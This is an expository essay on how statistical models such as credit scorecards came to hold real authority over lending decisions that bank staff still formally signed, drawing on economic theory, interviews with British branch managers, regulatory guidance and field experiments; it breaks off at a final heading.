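# When people kept the authority to decide but models made the decisions: credit scoring, bond ratings, trading desks and insurance

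## What is the difference between holding authority and making the decision?

In 1994 the British bank Barclays introduced Lending Advisor, a computer program that assessed business customers' loan requests. Branch managers still approved the loans. But one manager interviewed for *The Demise of the Bank Branch Manager* (Vik, 2014) recalled that he could grant a loan only if the program gave a positive result, and that a manager who overrode a negative one would be in trouble if the loan went bad.

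From the second half of the twentieth century, many lenders, bond-rating agencies, trading firms and insurers built statistical models to assess cases that their staff had previously assessed by judgement. They often left the final approval with a named person or a committee. That person or committee formally held the authority to decide, but whether they controlled the outcome varied from one business to the next.

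Formal authority is the recognised right to take or approve a decision, while real authority is effective control over what the decision turns out to be. Students of organisations already used the terms this way when the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a mathematical theory around them in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Their everyday example is a company in which shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. Everyone at the higher levels has the right to say no, but the people further down know more about the projects.

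A sign-off is a recorded human approval that a decision needs before it takes effect. It is ceremonial if removing it would leave the decisions unchanged. By this test, even the sign-off of a conscientious official who reads every file may be ceremonial if the official always agrees. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, instead treats approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate the decision. An approver could meet these conditions and still never change an outcome.

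### How approval and control come apart

Aghion and Tirole start with a boss, the principal, and a subordinate, the agent. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some are bad enough that neither wants to pick one at random. Each then tries to learn more. With probability E the principal learns what every project would bring, and otherwise she learns nothing. The agent learns the same things with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last.

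The principal has formal authority, so she has the last word. What she does with it depends on who has learned what:

- With probability E she is informed. She picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposes.
- With probability (1 − E)e she has learned nothing and the agent is informed. The agent proposes his favourite and she approves it, because she expects to gain something from it and has no better idea of her own.
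- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e) both are in the dark. The agent admits as much, and nothing goes ahead.

In the second case the agent makes the decision and the principal signs it. His real authority is therefore (1 − E)e.

Now write B for what the principal gains from her own favourite project, and g(E) for the cost of her effort. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The first term covers the cases the principal has studied, and the second covers the ones she approves on the agent's word. The symbol α is the share of B that she can expect when the agent's preferred project goes ahead. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests align. In the simplest version of the theory, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that she and the agent want the same one. One of the projects brings the principal B and the other brings her nothing.

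The superior keeps studying a decision until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit, which is (1 − αe)B. That benefit shrinks as the subordinate becomes more likely to know the answer (e) or to want what she wants (α). When both are likely, checking is a poor use of her time, and she can sensibly approve without looking even if nobody is lazy and nobody has fooled her.

The result depends on the assumed payoffs, as Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote. Suppose one of the plausible projects would lose the principal money and the agent can prove what he knows. Then a principal who has not studied the projects can still refuse to sign until the agent has ruled that one out. So formal authority is useful even to an uninformed principal, provided she can demand evidence and recognise it.

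### Putting a model in the subordinate's place

If a credit model returns a recommendation on every application, e = 1, and if the signatory studies 5% of the files, E = 0.05. She signs every decision, but the model's real authority is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, meaning that its recommendations determine 95% of the decisions.

Suppose there are 1,000 applications and α is 0.9 in the simple version, so the signatory would disagree with the model on 100 files if she studied them all. She picks 50 files at random, finds five disagreements and overrules the model on those. The other 95 decisions she would have disagreed with go through. (A rule that sent her the doubtful files first would do better, which is one reason it matters who chooses what she sees.) Her override rate is 0.5%, the same as that of a signatory who reads all 1,000 files alongside a much better model, with α at 0.995.

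The same formulas give the value of keeping her. If the firm dropped the sign-off and let the model decide, its expected gain per case would be αB, or 0.9B. With the sign-off it is 0.905B, before counting her time. In general the difference is E(1 − α)B − g(E), so the sign-off can add value only if someone studies cases and would sometimes disagree with the model.

The analogy between a subordinate and a piece of software is imperfect in several ways, most obviously because a credit model has no interests that could agree with the signatory's. α therefore has to describe the aims of whoever built or tuned the model. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues similarly that an AI agent with no ambition of its own is a perfect instrument for the people who set its objective, its permitted actions and its data. Those people may be outside the firm. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park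 (2026) studied commercial language models used for business advice and argued that they can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. In Park's experiments, an open model became much less able to change its recommendation, even under legitimate pressure from context, after its developer trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. The training also changed which groups the advice favoured. A firm that buys such a system can rewrite its instructions but cannot undo that training, whereas a bank with its own scoring formula can change the formula itself.

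The agent in the theory admits when he has learned nothing, but a scoring formula produces a number for every applicant, including the kinds of applicant for which there is hardly any data. Setting e = 1 therefore treats the formula as better informed than it is, and its errors have to be counted in α. As a result, α mixes two different problems, a model with the wrong objective and a model that performs badly on the right one.

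The theory also assumes that the principal knows α, but a real signatory has only an impression of it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that AI systems may gain informal authority from superior abilities "whether real or perceived". A signatory who overrates a model will study less than she should.

The last difference is that light supervision can motivate a person but not a model. Much of Aghion and Tirole's paper is about the benefits of leaving agents alone. An agent who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so a principal who interferes less gets more initiative. In their theory, the best-run firm always overloads its managers, because employees can believe that a busy boss will leave them alone. A scoring formula, however, works equally well no matter how often people override it. Supervising it lightly saves the signatory's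 time and may encourage the staff who develop the model or prepare the files.

### What shifts control to the subordinate

Aghion and Tirole name six things that increase a subordinate's real authority while the boss keeps formal authority: overload, lenient rules, urgency, reputation, performance measurement and having several superiors. Most of these also apply when a person signs off on a model's decisions, though some fit less well.

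Overload is the simplest reason a principal can hold authority without making the decision. The more subordinates she oversees, the harder it is to spare an extra hour for any one of them, and the less she knows about each. For a signatory, the equivalent is the number of files per day. Urgency has a similar effect. In one version of the theory, the principal starts checking only when a proposal arrives, and each day she spends checking uses up a day of the project's useful life. The shorter that life, the sooner she gives up and approves. If α is high enough, she approves without checking at all.

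Performance measurement works through pay. An agent who earns a share of the results tries harder to find a good project, and the principal has less reason to watch him. A scoring formula isn't paid, but a good record of past predictions could plausibly give the person who signs the decision less reason to check it.

A boss with many subordinates may let through some proposals that she would have decided differently, to build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. Aghion and Tirole rightly separate this from rubber-stamping, because she has looked at the case and chosen to hold back.

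Having several superiors can strengthen or weaken scrutiny of an agent. When owners split the returns, each is tempted to leave the checking to the others. Whether the total amount of checking rises or falls depends on assumptions about the cost of effort. Superiors who want different things may check and veto more, or the agent may play them off against each other. The theory alone therefore cannot settle whether a second signature on a form strengthens scrutiny or weakens it.

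The paper mentions lenient rules in its abstract but has no section on them. The closest thing in the text is a requirement that several superiors all agree before any of them can intervene, which makes intervention harder. The practice at Barclays also made intervention harder, by making an override dangerous for the manager who used it.

### The signatory who never refuses

Someone who approves every proposal may still have control. The arithmetic above held α fixed, as though the proposals would stay the same without the sign-off, but human subordinates would often propose different things if they didn't need approval.

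If a lending director rejects every loan to a casino, her staff will soon stop proposing them. From then on she approves everything that reaches her desk, yet her staff follow her wishes on casinos more fully than when she had to refuse one a week. She is a powerful rubber stamp, because the prospect of her refusal shapes what people propose. A powerless rubber stamp also approves everything, but does so because she cannot judge the proposals or does not dare to reject them. The two have identical approval records. Aghion and Tirole warn that researchers who measure real authority by counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates have to correct for the proposals that the subordinates never made.

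The powerful rubber stamp is not ceremonial by the earlier definition, because the casino loans would come back if her sign-off were abolished, though perhaps only after the staff noticed she was gone.

This defence only partly works for a person who signs for a model, because a scoring formula does not anticipate refusals. Refusals can affect its output only through other people, such as developers who retune it after complaints or sales staff who learn which applications are not worth entering. This is slower, and it fails if nobody passes the refusals on. The threat of refusal also has to be believable. A signatory who never opens a file cannot tell which recommendations to refuse, and the people upstream may well work this out. At Barclays it was instead the manager who held back, for fear of how the bank would react.

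In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered an explanation for why an organisation would keep a sign-off that does nothing. They argued that organisations adopt the offices and procedures that law and public opinion expect, and that doing so brings them legitimacy, and with it money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the procedures improve the work. Where the procedures get in the way, the organisation keeps its formal structure while staff get the job done by other means, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

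In one of their examples, a firm commissions an econometric analysis that nobody may read, understand or believe. The analysis still reassures investors, and if the firm's plan fails, the managers can point to it as evidence that they acted prudently. A signature can serve the same purpose. Vik describes a branch manager at Midland, another British bank. Midland had taken lending powers away from its branch managers, but it gave him a small lending limit to support the idea that he still had authority.

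Meyer and Rowan did not think of this as fraud. In their account, people who keep up the form also tend to commit themselves to making things work behind it, and they took no position on whether such organisations do better or worse overall. They expected ceremony to matter most where results are hard to judge, as in schools. Banks can count bad loans, so they ought to have less room for ceremony in choosing borrowers than in presenting the choice to customers. Meyer and Rowan also predicted that organisations that depend on ceremony would avoid inspection, because an inspector might find the gap between the form and the work. If that holds here, the firms whose sign-offs are most ceremonial are also the least likely to have checked whether those sign-offs change anything.

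## How did credit scores take over decisions that bank staff still signed?

A scorecard is a formula that turns facts about a loan applicant into points that rank the risk of default. The first commercial scorecards, in the late 1950s, were tables of points printed on sheets of cardboard. A clerk asked the applicant the usual questions, looked up the points for each answer and added them up. The lender's management had already set a cut-off score, and the policy was to accept applicants above it and refuse those below it.

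### How a scorecard works

The American scoring company Fair Isaac sent its customers an example scorecard in 1977, which Poon (2012), in *What Lenders See*, reproduces. The points are realistic, though Poon thinks the table is probably a composite. Four of its rows ran roughly like this:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Bank account | none 10, savings only 20, checking only 28, both 34 |
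| Credit from finance companies | any 0, none listed 22 |
| Worst entry in the credit bureau's report | no bad entry 16, no rating 5, one bad entry −13, two or more −40 |
| Credit inquiries in the past six months | fewer than two 10, two −2, three −4, more than three −10, no record 7 |

Suppose a lender used only these rows, with a cut-off of 45. Ann has both kinds of bank account and no finance company credit, but her report contains one bad entry and two recent inquiries. She scores 34 + 22 − 13 − 2 = 41, so the policy is to refuse her. Bob has only a savings account and already borrows from a finance company, but his report is clean and shows one inquiry. He scores 20 + 0 + 16 + 10 = 46, and the policy is to accept him.

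An override is a human decision that departs from the cut-off rule. In a low-side override, the loan officer accepts an applicant who scored below the cut-off. For example, the officer may lend to Ann because they know that her bad entry came from a bill she disputed and later paid. In a high-side override, the officer refuses an applicant who scored above the cut-off, as they might refuse Bob if they know that his employer is about to close.

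Ann's bad entry gave her 29 fewer points than a clean report would have, but she could have made them up elsewhere. Many banks had used much cruder rules to choose whom to mail credit card offers. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) describes how they drew up long lists of absolute requirements and dropped anyone who failed a single one. With a score, management can instead move the cut-off, and if it is set at 40, both Ann and Bob get their loans.

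The points come from the lender's old files. Fair Isaac's analysts took a sample of closed accounts and recorded what the lender knew when each customer applied and how the loan turned out. They then worked out which facts separated the good accounts from the bad ones. Somebody had to decide what "bad" meant, and lenders differed. It could be one missed payment, two in a year, or three months without paying. The files covered only people the lender had chosen to lend to, so the scorecard reflected the loan officers' past choices.

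A credit score gives the odds of repayment for a group of people. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, gives an example. When the analysts build the scorecard, there are 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200. Later, perhaps because the economy has worsened, there are only 30. The scorecard may still rank applicants in the right order, but the share of accounts that go bad at that score has risen from about 1.6% to 3.2%. To return to its old loss rate, the bank has to raise the cut-off score. So a clerk who follows a scorecard is applying both the analysts' estimate of who is risky and management's decision about how much risk to take.

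### What happened to British branch managers

Vik's evidence on Britain comes from interviews with 32 retired bank staff, 25 of whom had managed branches. *The computer says no*, an article, is based on the same interviews. Eighteen of the staff came from Midland or HSBC, which took Midland over, ten from Barclays, two from Lloyds and none from NatWest, the other large bank. Most had volunteered after seeing an appeal in their bank's retirement magazine. Vik warns that the findings do not generalise to all managers or banks, and that the managers' view is partial. Their accounts were hard to check against the banks' archives, which held few documents on lending practice and kept recent ones closed for 30 years. People who lost status in a reorganisation may also remember the old system kindly.

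In that system, each manager could lend up to a personal limit without asking anyone. The limit was a mark of rank. One Barclays manager retired with a limit of £1 million. A Midland manager never used his £500,000 limit because every loan he dealt with was bigger.

A manager who lent badly could lose all this. Midland circulated a daily list of appointments, and staff understood what had happened when a colleague moved to duties where "his signature is no longer required". The phrase referred to a punishment, not to automation. The bank had stopped trusting him to commit its money, and he was again a clerk in a back office.

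Banks adopted credit scoring piecemeal. Barclays used a central scoring system for Barclaycard from the card's launch in 1966, so branches had very little influence over who got one. In 1979 an internal report at Lloyds recommended scoring in branches so that senior clerks could take over personal lending, with the eventual aim of centralising it. Barclays was scoring personal loans by about 1982. Midland began to introduce a manual scorecard for business loans around 1990 and, a few years later, a computer program that returned "pass", "refer" or "fail".

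At HSBC, the business score was at first only advice. As the bank grew more confident in it, overriding it became harder and finally impossible, even for managers with the authority to make the loan. The bank also applied scoring to larger and larger loans. One manager, Jonathan, could approve loans of up to £100,000 himself. In 2002 HSBC decided that the system could handle business loans up to that size, and it cut the junior managers who had been making them, including Jonathan. By 2004, he said, the bank's remaining branch managers were managers "in title only".

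At HSBC, the period when people formally approved what the score had determined was a stage on the way to removing them. Barclays' Lending Advisor, which managers could override only at their own risk, belongs to the same stage.

Barclays also discouraged overrides in the other direction. Barry, a manager there, sometimes refused personal loans to customers with passing scores because he knew their history and thought the debt would be too much for them. The bank reprimanded him and said his reasons were not relevant. Barry was considering the customer's welfare, while the score measured the risk to the bank. A customer can repay a loan in full and still have been better off without it, so a more accurate score would not have settled the disagreement.

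### Why managers stopped overriding

Scoring also protected managers from blame. Laurence, a manager at Midland and then HSBC, said that if a scored loan went bad, the branch was safe because the loan had passed at the time. When a subsidiary of the Bank of Scotland introduced scoring, its management used this protection as a major selling point to staff. But a manager who overrode the score risked demotion to a smaller branch or the loss of his lending authority if the loan went bad.

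Suppose Ann's manager is 99% sure she will repay, and the bank would lend at those odds. If he overrides the score and she repays, the bank earns some interest and probably nobody notices. If she defaults, he has to explain himself. If he refuses her, he has no default to explain. A bank can therefore let managers override the score and still see almost no overrides, even from managers who often think the score is wrong.

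Managers were already held responsible for their bad loans before scoring, but scoring gave them a way to avoid that responsibility.

Much of the authority that branch managers lost passed to other people rather than to credit scores. In the early 1980s Midland moved most business lending out of its branches and into area offices, where specialist lenders made the decisions. It moved the work back to the branches in the 1990s, and HSBC moved it out again in the 2000s. Vik describes a London property developer who took a large loan to buy a hotel after his bank had centralised its business lending, and who lost everything in the recession of the early 1990s. His old branch manager said he would never have allowed the loan, because the developer had never run a hotel. The manager was speaking with hindsight, but if he was right, the bank lost the benefit of his knowledge because it moved the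 decision to a distant office, not because it used a score.

People also kept deciding the largest loans. Kieran, who managed an HSBC branch in the early 2000s, said business scoring never affected him because his loans were always above the threshold.

The managers disagreed about whether credit scoring improved lending. Most accepted it for personal loans, which interested them less and had become too numerous to assess by hand, but they were divided over business loans. Harold, from Barclays, thought no branch manager could match a database showing the normal profit margin for each type of business across the country. Sean, from a smaller bank, called business lending "a much finer art". Harry, from Midland, was frightened by the idea of a clerk granting a builder an overdraft without asking anything about the business. But he also remembered a manager in 1965 who had never visited the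 branch's biggest customer and needed directions to the premises. The banks blamed the loan interview for many of their bad debts in the 1980s and 1990s. Interviews with managers cannot show who was right, because that takes records of how the loans turned out or experiments on loan officers.

### Why American lenders wanted scorecards

William Fair and Earl Isaac founded Fair Isaac in California in 1956. Both worked in operations research, a field that used mathematics to improve repeated operations. They wrote to fifty of the country's top consumer lenders to explain credit scoring, and only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. Fair Isaac had installed its first scorecards there by 1958, and by 1960 it had a system for all of American Investment's roughly 800 offices. The clerks had no calculators, so Fair Isaac designed the scoring to require only addition.

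Poon argues that the scorecard's designers were offering executives control over their staff. They never meant it to replace clerks, and it didn't. In the 1950s, lenders' credit policies were often unwritten. A Pennsylvania bank vice-president complained in 1957 that many banks had discovered, when a loan officer suddenly died or fell ill, that all the credit information was in his head. Written policies helped, but they still relied on each loan officer's judgment. One rule of thumb was to take a second look at anyone whose monthly payments would exceed 25% of income, but the loan officer had to decide what to make of that second look. With a scorecard, two clerks in different towns who heard the same answers would reach the same total, and executives could change the policy everywhere by changing one number.

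The clerk's discretion went partly to the formula and partly to executives. At first the executives also had a good deal of control over the formula, because Fair Isaac built each scorecard from the lender's own records, at a cost of roughly $32,000. In the 1980s, at its clients' request, the company began to supply generic scorecards built from the data of credit bureaus, which collect people's borrowing records. Its analysts resisted for a while because they had long believed that a model made for one lender would not suit another. A bank that bought generic scores could still choose its own cut-off, but it shared the formula with its competitors and had no say over the points.

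American law gave credit scoring some help in the 1970s. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex and marital status, at a time when mortgage lenders commonly discounted working women's wages. In 1976 it extended the Act to race, religion, age and several other characteristics. According to a White House file on the bill (Ford Presidential Library, 1976), a lender that wanted to consider age would need a statistically sound scoring system that did not count older age against anyone. The Federal Reserve Board's proposed definition of such a system, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (1976) sent out in a circular, described a numerical score with points for key questions weighted by past experience. Fair Isaac had been selling scoring systems of this kind since 1958.

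As the OCC later summarised the rules, a lender with a sound scorecard could give points for age as long as applicants aged 62 or over were not disadvantaged. A loan officer working by judgement could consider age only if it related to something else about the applicant, such as the length of their career. This gave scoring a narrow advantage, but the law did not require anyone to use a scorecard.

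Mortgages followed in 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, decided that every mortgage application would need a FICO score, Fair Isaac's version of the credit bureau score. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* calls this the watershed for mass-market scoring. The score then became a fixed part of automated underwriting systems, the programs that assess mortgage applications. Lenders that wanted to sell loans to the two companies now had to consider a score they had not calculated, whatever their own staff thought of the borrower.

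The score was also convenient to blame. Mortgage brokers told rejected buyers that FICO was the reason, much as Laurence's branch could point to the score when a loan went bad. California passed a law on the matter in 2000, and Fair Isaac, under threat of a federal disclosure rule, set up a website where people could pay to see their scores.

### How judgement became an exception to count

Once a bank sets a cut-off score, it can count how often its staff override it. The OCC told banks how to do this in its 1997 guidance. The high-side override rate is the share of applicants scoring above the cut-off whom staff refused, and the low-side rate is the share of applicants scoring below it whom staff approved.

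The OCC also sorted overrides by reason. Some follow a special rule that management has made for a certain kind of application. Others rest on information the scorecard leaves out, such as large deposits at the bank, and still others on what the OCC called "gut feeling". The OCC wanted banks to set maximum override rates, record the reason for every override, track how the resulting loans performed, and phase out any overrides they could not show to be effective. Its examiners had found excessive overrides at some banks, and it worried that too many would defeat the purpose of a scoring model.

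The OCC still allowed some overrides. It accepted that a reasonable rate depended on the product and on how the bank used its model, and that the rate might rise temporarily when a bank first switched to scoring. It also thought overrides could help improve the model, since a pattern in them might reveal a factor the scorecard was missing.

The OCC counted overrides strictly, however. Some banks had no single cut-off. They sent applicants with scores from 190 to 210 to an analyst, who decided by judgement, and they left these cases out of their override figures. The OCC thought this inappropriate and told them to treat 210 as the cut-off. For example, a bank might have 300 applicants who score below 190 and 100 in the band, and approve 6 of the first group and 60 of the second. The bank would report a low-side override rate of 6 out of 300, or 2%, while the OCC would count 66 out of 400,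 or 16.5%. The decisions are the same in both cases, but the OCC would count the analyst's 60 approvals as departures from the model, even though the bank had set those cases aside for human judgement.

The demand for proof was also harder to meet for some overrides than for others. A bank that lends against the score eventually finds out whether the borrower repays, but a bank that refuses against the score has no loan to observe. It could check the applicant's credit report a few years later to see whether the applicant repaid other lenders, but its ordinary reports on overdue loans would not cover the applicant. Barry's refusals were of this kind, and they were harder still to justify because he made them to prevent harm to the customer, which reports on loan losses don't measure.

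Still, there was a good argument for keeping overrides rare, because an officer who is allowed to depart from the score might do so for people he likes. OCC examiners looked for this by comparing applicants who had benefited from overrides with applicants from protected groups who had similar scores but got no loan. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* quoted an official who warned that frequent overriding risked uneven treatment, though he accepted overrides that banks made "on a fair and equal basis". Bankers also repeated a rumour that examiners became suspicious of override rates above 10%. The trade website BankersOnline reported the rumour but noted that no such figure appeared in the examination procedures.

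Under a policy like this, a low override rate may mean only that staff have learned that disagreeing brings paperwork and questions.

The approach was still in use in 2024, when the FDIC (2024), the agency that insures American bank deposits, told examiners in its examination manual to expect management to review how overrides performed. But on April 17, 2026 the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance and the broader model risk guidance it had issued with the Federal Reserve in 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the replacement, a set of principles that the three federal banking agencies share. The principles cover how banks develop, test, monitor and govern their models, including models they buy from outside. The announcement does not mention overrides.

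The new guidance is also much softer. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. The agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use AI.

### Loans with no human step

Some lenders no longer have a person approve each loan. Upstart, an American company founded in 2012, supplies machine-learning credit models to more than 100 banks and credit unions. Upstart (2026) reports that more than 90% of its loans are "fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart". The figure counts loans, not applications, so it doesn't show how often a person reviewed a refusal. It also covers only Upstart's side of the process, not what the banks' own staff did.

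Banks are still the lenders in Upstart's marketplace programme. Cross River Bank, FinWise Bank, Customers Bank and DR Bank make its consumer loans, according to the rating agency KBRA. Upstart also licenses its technology to lenders, which use its application pages, credit model and applicant checks to make loans under their own underwriting standards. Under either arrangement, a bank can decide in advance what kinds of loan it will accept and need not consider any particular borrower.

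The business can grow much faster than its staff. Upstart's lending volume rose by 86% in 2025 while its headcount rose by 18%, according to its *Letter to Shareholders*, so volume per employee rose by about 58%. If people had to read every file, that growth would be very hard to achieve.

Upstart also keeps changing the model. At the end of 2025 it released a version trained partly on people who had applied through Upstart but borrowed elsewhere. This addresses an old weakness of scorecards, which learned only from customers the lender had accepted, and Upstart reports that accuracy improved most on loans it had not previously won. When Upstart retrains its model, a partner bank's borrowers can change without anyone at the bank reconsidering a case. How much real authority the bank keeps depends on its standards, because if they exclude nobody the model would accept, Upstart is choosing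 the bank's borrowers.

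## Does a loan officer's judgement add anything once there is a score?

In late 2010 BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, was preparing to add credit scores to the applications its loan committees reviewed. It let researchers choose at random which applications would include a score. The results, reported in *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015), suggest that a score can make people work harder and not only replace them.

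BancaMia's customers have no audited accounts, so its loan officers collect the facts themselves. To estimate a small restaurant's sales, an officer might count the tables served at lunchtime and multiply by the average price of a meal. The officer then takes the file to a committee with the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The committee can approve the loan, change its size or length, or refuse it. If it can't decide, it refers the file to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information. Both are expensive. A regional manager's basic wage is at least four times a loan officer's.

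The trial ran for four months in eight branches and covered 1,421 applications. As a committee began to discuss each one, a research assistant drew a random number to decide what the members would see. For some applications they saw no score, which was the bank's usual practice. For others they saw the score from the start. For the rest they had to record a provisional decision first, knowing they would see the score right after.

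Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. Scores cut this by 4.6 percentage points, to about 6.4%. Committees with scores also spent longer on each file, about 5.4 minutes instead of 4.7, and the extra time went mostly to the slower cases.

Committees that had to decide before seeing the score also settled more cases, and about 75% of their improvement came before the score appeared. At that stage they had no more information than committees without a score, and the formula used only facts already in the file. But they knew that everyone in the room would soon be able to compare their decision with a score. They almost never changed a decision after seeing the score, so counting only those changes would miss most of the score's effect.

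Paravisini and Schoar could not establish exactly why the prospect of a score had this effect. One of their suggestions is that committee members could point to the score if a difficult loan went bad. Scores also protected British branch managers from blame, but that protection discouraged them from departing from the score. Nobody at BancaMia had to follow the score, so the protection may have made committees more willing to decide. Real authority moved down from regional managers to the committees, whereas at HSBC scoring took decisions away from the branches.

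The evidence that BancaMia's loans got better is weaker. Default rates did not differ significantly between the randomised groups. But by the third month the committees were settling as many cases without a score as with one, which suggests they had learned to guess the score from the file. That would hide part of any effect, so Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones. Defaults fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other branches, from a base of 9.5%, though the estimate is significant only by a lenient standard. The committees also refused almost nobody (0.3% of their decisions without a score), because the officers had already screened out weak applicants in the field. The trial is therefore better evidence on how much to lend, and who decides it, than on whom to turn away.

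### Officers who could not override the score

BancaMia's score was only advice, but *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a large European bank where the score was binding. The bank rated applicants for consumer loans from 1 (best) to 24, partly using a score from Schufa, the German credit bureau. Its system rejected anyone rated worse than the cut-off, and loan officers could not override a rejection. But the officers entered the applicant's income, debts and expenses, and they could change these entries and request a new rating.

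On 4 May 2009, for example, an officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a net income of €1,900 a month. It was rated 12 and failed, because the cut-off was 11. The officer changed the income entered to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. It failed again when the officer entered debts of €19,000. The officer then changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

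Berg and colleagues studied 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010, for which officers requested 442,255 ratings. Some of the repeat attempts were probably honest corrections. But officers made more of them when an application had just failed, and this pattern shifted with the cut-off. A rating of 12 passed until the end of 2008, when the cut-off was 14, but failed from January 2009. Applications first rated 12 then got 0.83 more attempts on average than before.

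The loans that officers pushed through turned out worse than other loans with the same final rating. This counts against the more generous explanation, that the officers knew their customers were better risks than the formula implied and were correcting it in the only way open to them. Among loans accepted at 11, the new cut-off, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, against 7.8% of those with one or two. There was no significant gap at ratings safely inside the cut-off. An applicant's first rating also predicted default, but the improvement from first rating to last did not.

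The officers had little reason to care whether customers repaid. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their fixed salary, depended on the volume and terms of the loans they made and not on repayment. When management tightened the cut-off, it left their targets unchanged. In a later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues estimate that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

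The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt on each application, so the records showed a low-side override rate of zero, as if officers never lent against the model. But the officers had real authority over some of the loans, because they controlled the facts that went into the formula. Although the bank checked a random sample of loans for documents such as salary certificates, an officer could leave out a debt without needing a document to support the omission. One risk management system kept every attempt, but the bank had rarely used it, and most officers did not know that it recorded their attempts.

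Paying loan officers by volume can also lower standards where they openly have a say in approvals. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied an experiment in which a lender switched loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. Their rate of making loans rose by 31%, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. The officers also gained influence over which loans the lender approved. At BancaMia, by contrast, committee members' bonuses depended on how well the branch's loans performed as well as how many it made.

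### Two experiments with opposite results

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, found that human discretion improved on a machine's recommendations. They ran an experiment with 428 trade creditors, suppliers that let business customers pay after delivery. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company that uses a neural network to predict whether a customer will pay on time and then recommends how much credit to allow. At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended amount based on what they knew about the customer.

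The experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine, because suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendation. Across the sample, the credit that suppliers gave differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. But many of them had to justify a departure or get a senior manager's approval, and they needed a Credit2B report for their files. The slider let suppliers change the figure in the report itself, so the paperwork matched their decision.

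Suppliers who had the slider moved further from the recommendations, and their customers paid better. The share of credit that went from current to overdue fell by 13% more than for the other suppliers. The gain came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no measurable difference for public companies or private ones with accounts. The model had the least information about the obscure companies, but a supplier might know them from their orders and conversations. One customer promised to pay its supplier eventually, because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms from the get-go".

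When suppliers were competing for the same customers, the slider led to worse payment. Costello and colleagues suggest that these suppliers were deliberately taking more risk to win sales. The model predicted only payment, so a supplier might sensibly overrule it for the sake of the business. Orders grew by 68% more among suppliers with the slider, which is surprisingly large given that their total lending did not change. That figure covers each supplier's whole business, so we can't tell from it whether the late payers brought in the extra orders. The study followed payments for only two months after the month in which the slider came into use. The researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

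Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, found the opposite at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. The lender launched an automated underwriting system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to either the system or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans. The system's loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, against 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. They carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, yet the borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default.

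The underwriters did especially badly on loans just below a threshold set by the lender. If a high-risk borrower wanted a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate. Just below that threshold, underwriters could still offer a competitive price, and they took on riskier borrowers at lower interest rates than the machine charged. After three years, the default rate on these loans was 8 percentage points lower for the machine. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of interest, because underwriters wanted to beat rival lenders to the loan. This is a milder form of the problem at the European bank, since an underwriter could favour these borrowers without altering any figures.

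These comparisons cover only loans that the lender made. They do not show whether the underwriters won more business by charging less.

The results from the suppliers and the car lender are compatible. The car lender replaced the person's judgement with the machine's output, and did not test whether a person who started from that output could improve it. The suppliers also sold to the companies they were assessing, while the car lender's underwriters worked on applications that dealerships had sent in.

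A more puzzling difference is that people helped with difficult cases at the suppliers but did worst on them at the car lender. In the 2025 journal version of *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen and colleagues report that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier and more complex ones. They counted a loan as complex if its outcome was hard to predict from the recorded facts. An underwriter has an advantage over the machine on such a loan only if they know something that isn't in the file. The suppliers' obscure customers were also hard for the model to judge, but the suppliers had dealt with them.

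### When the past was a poor guide

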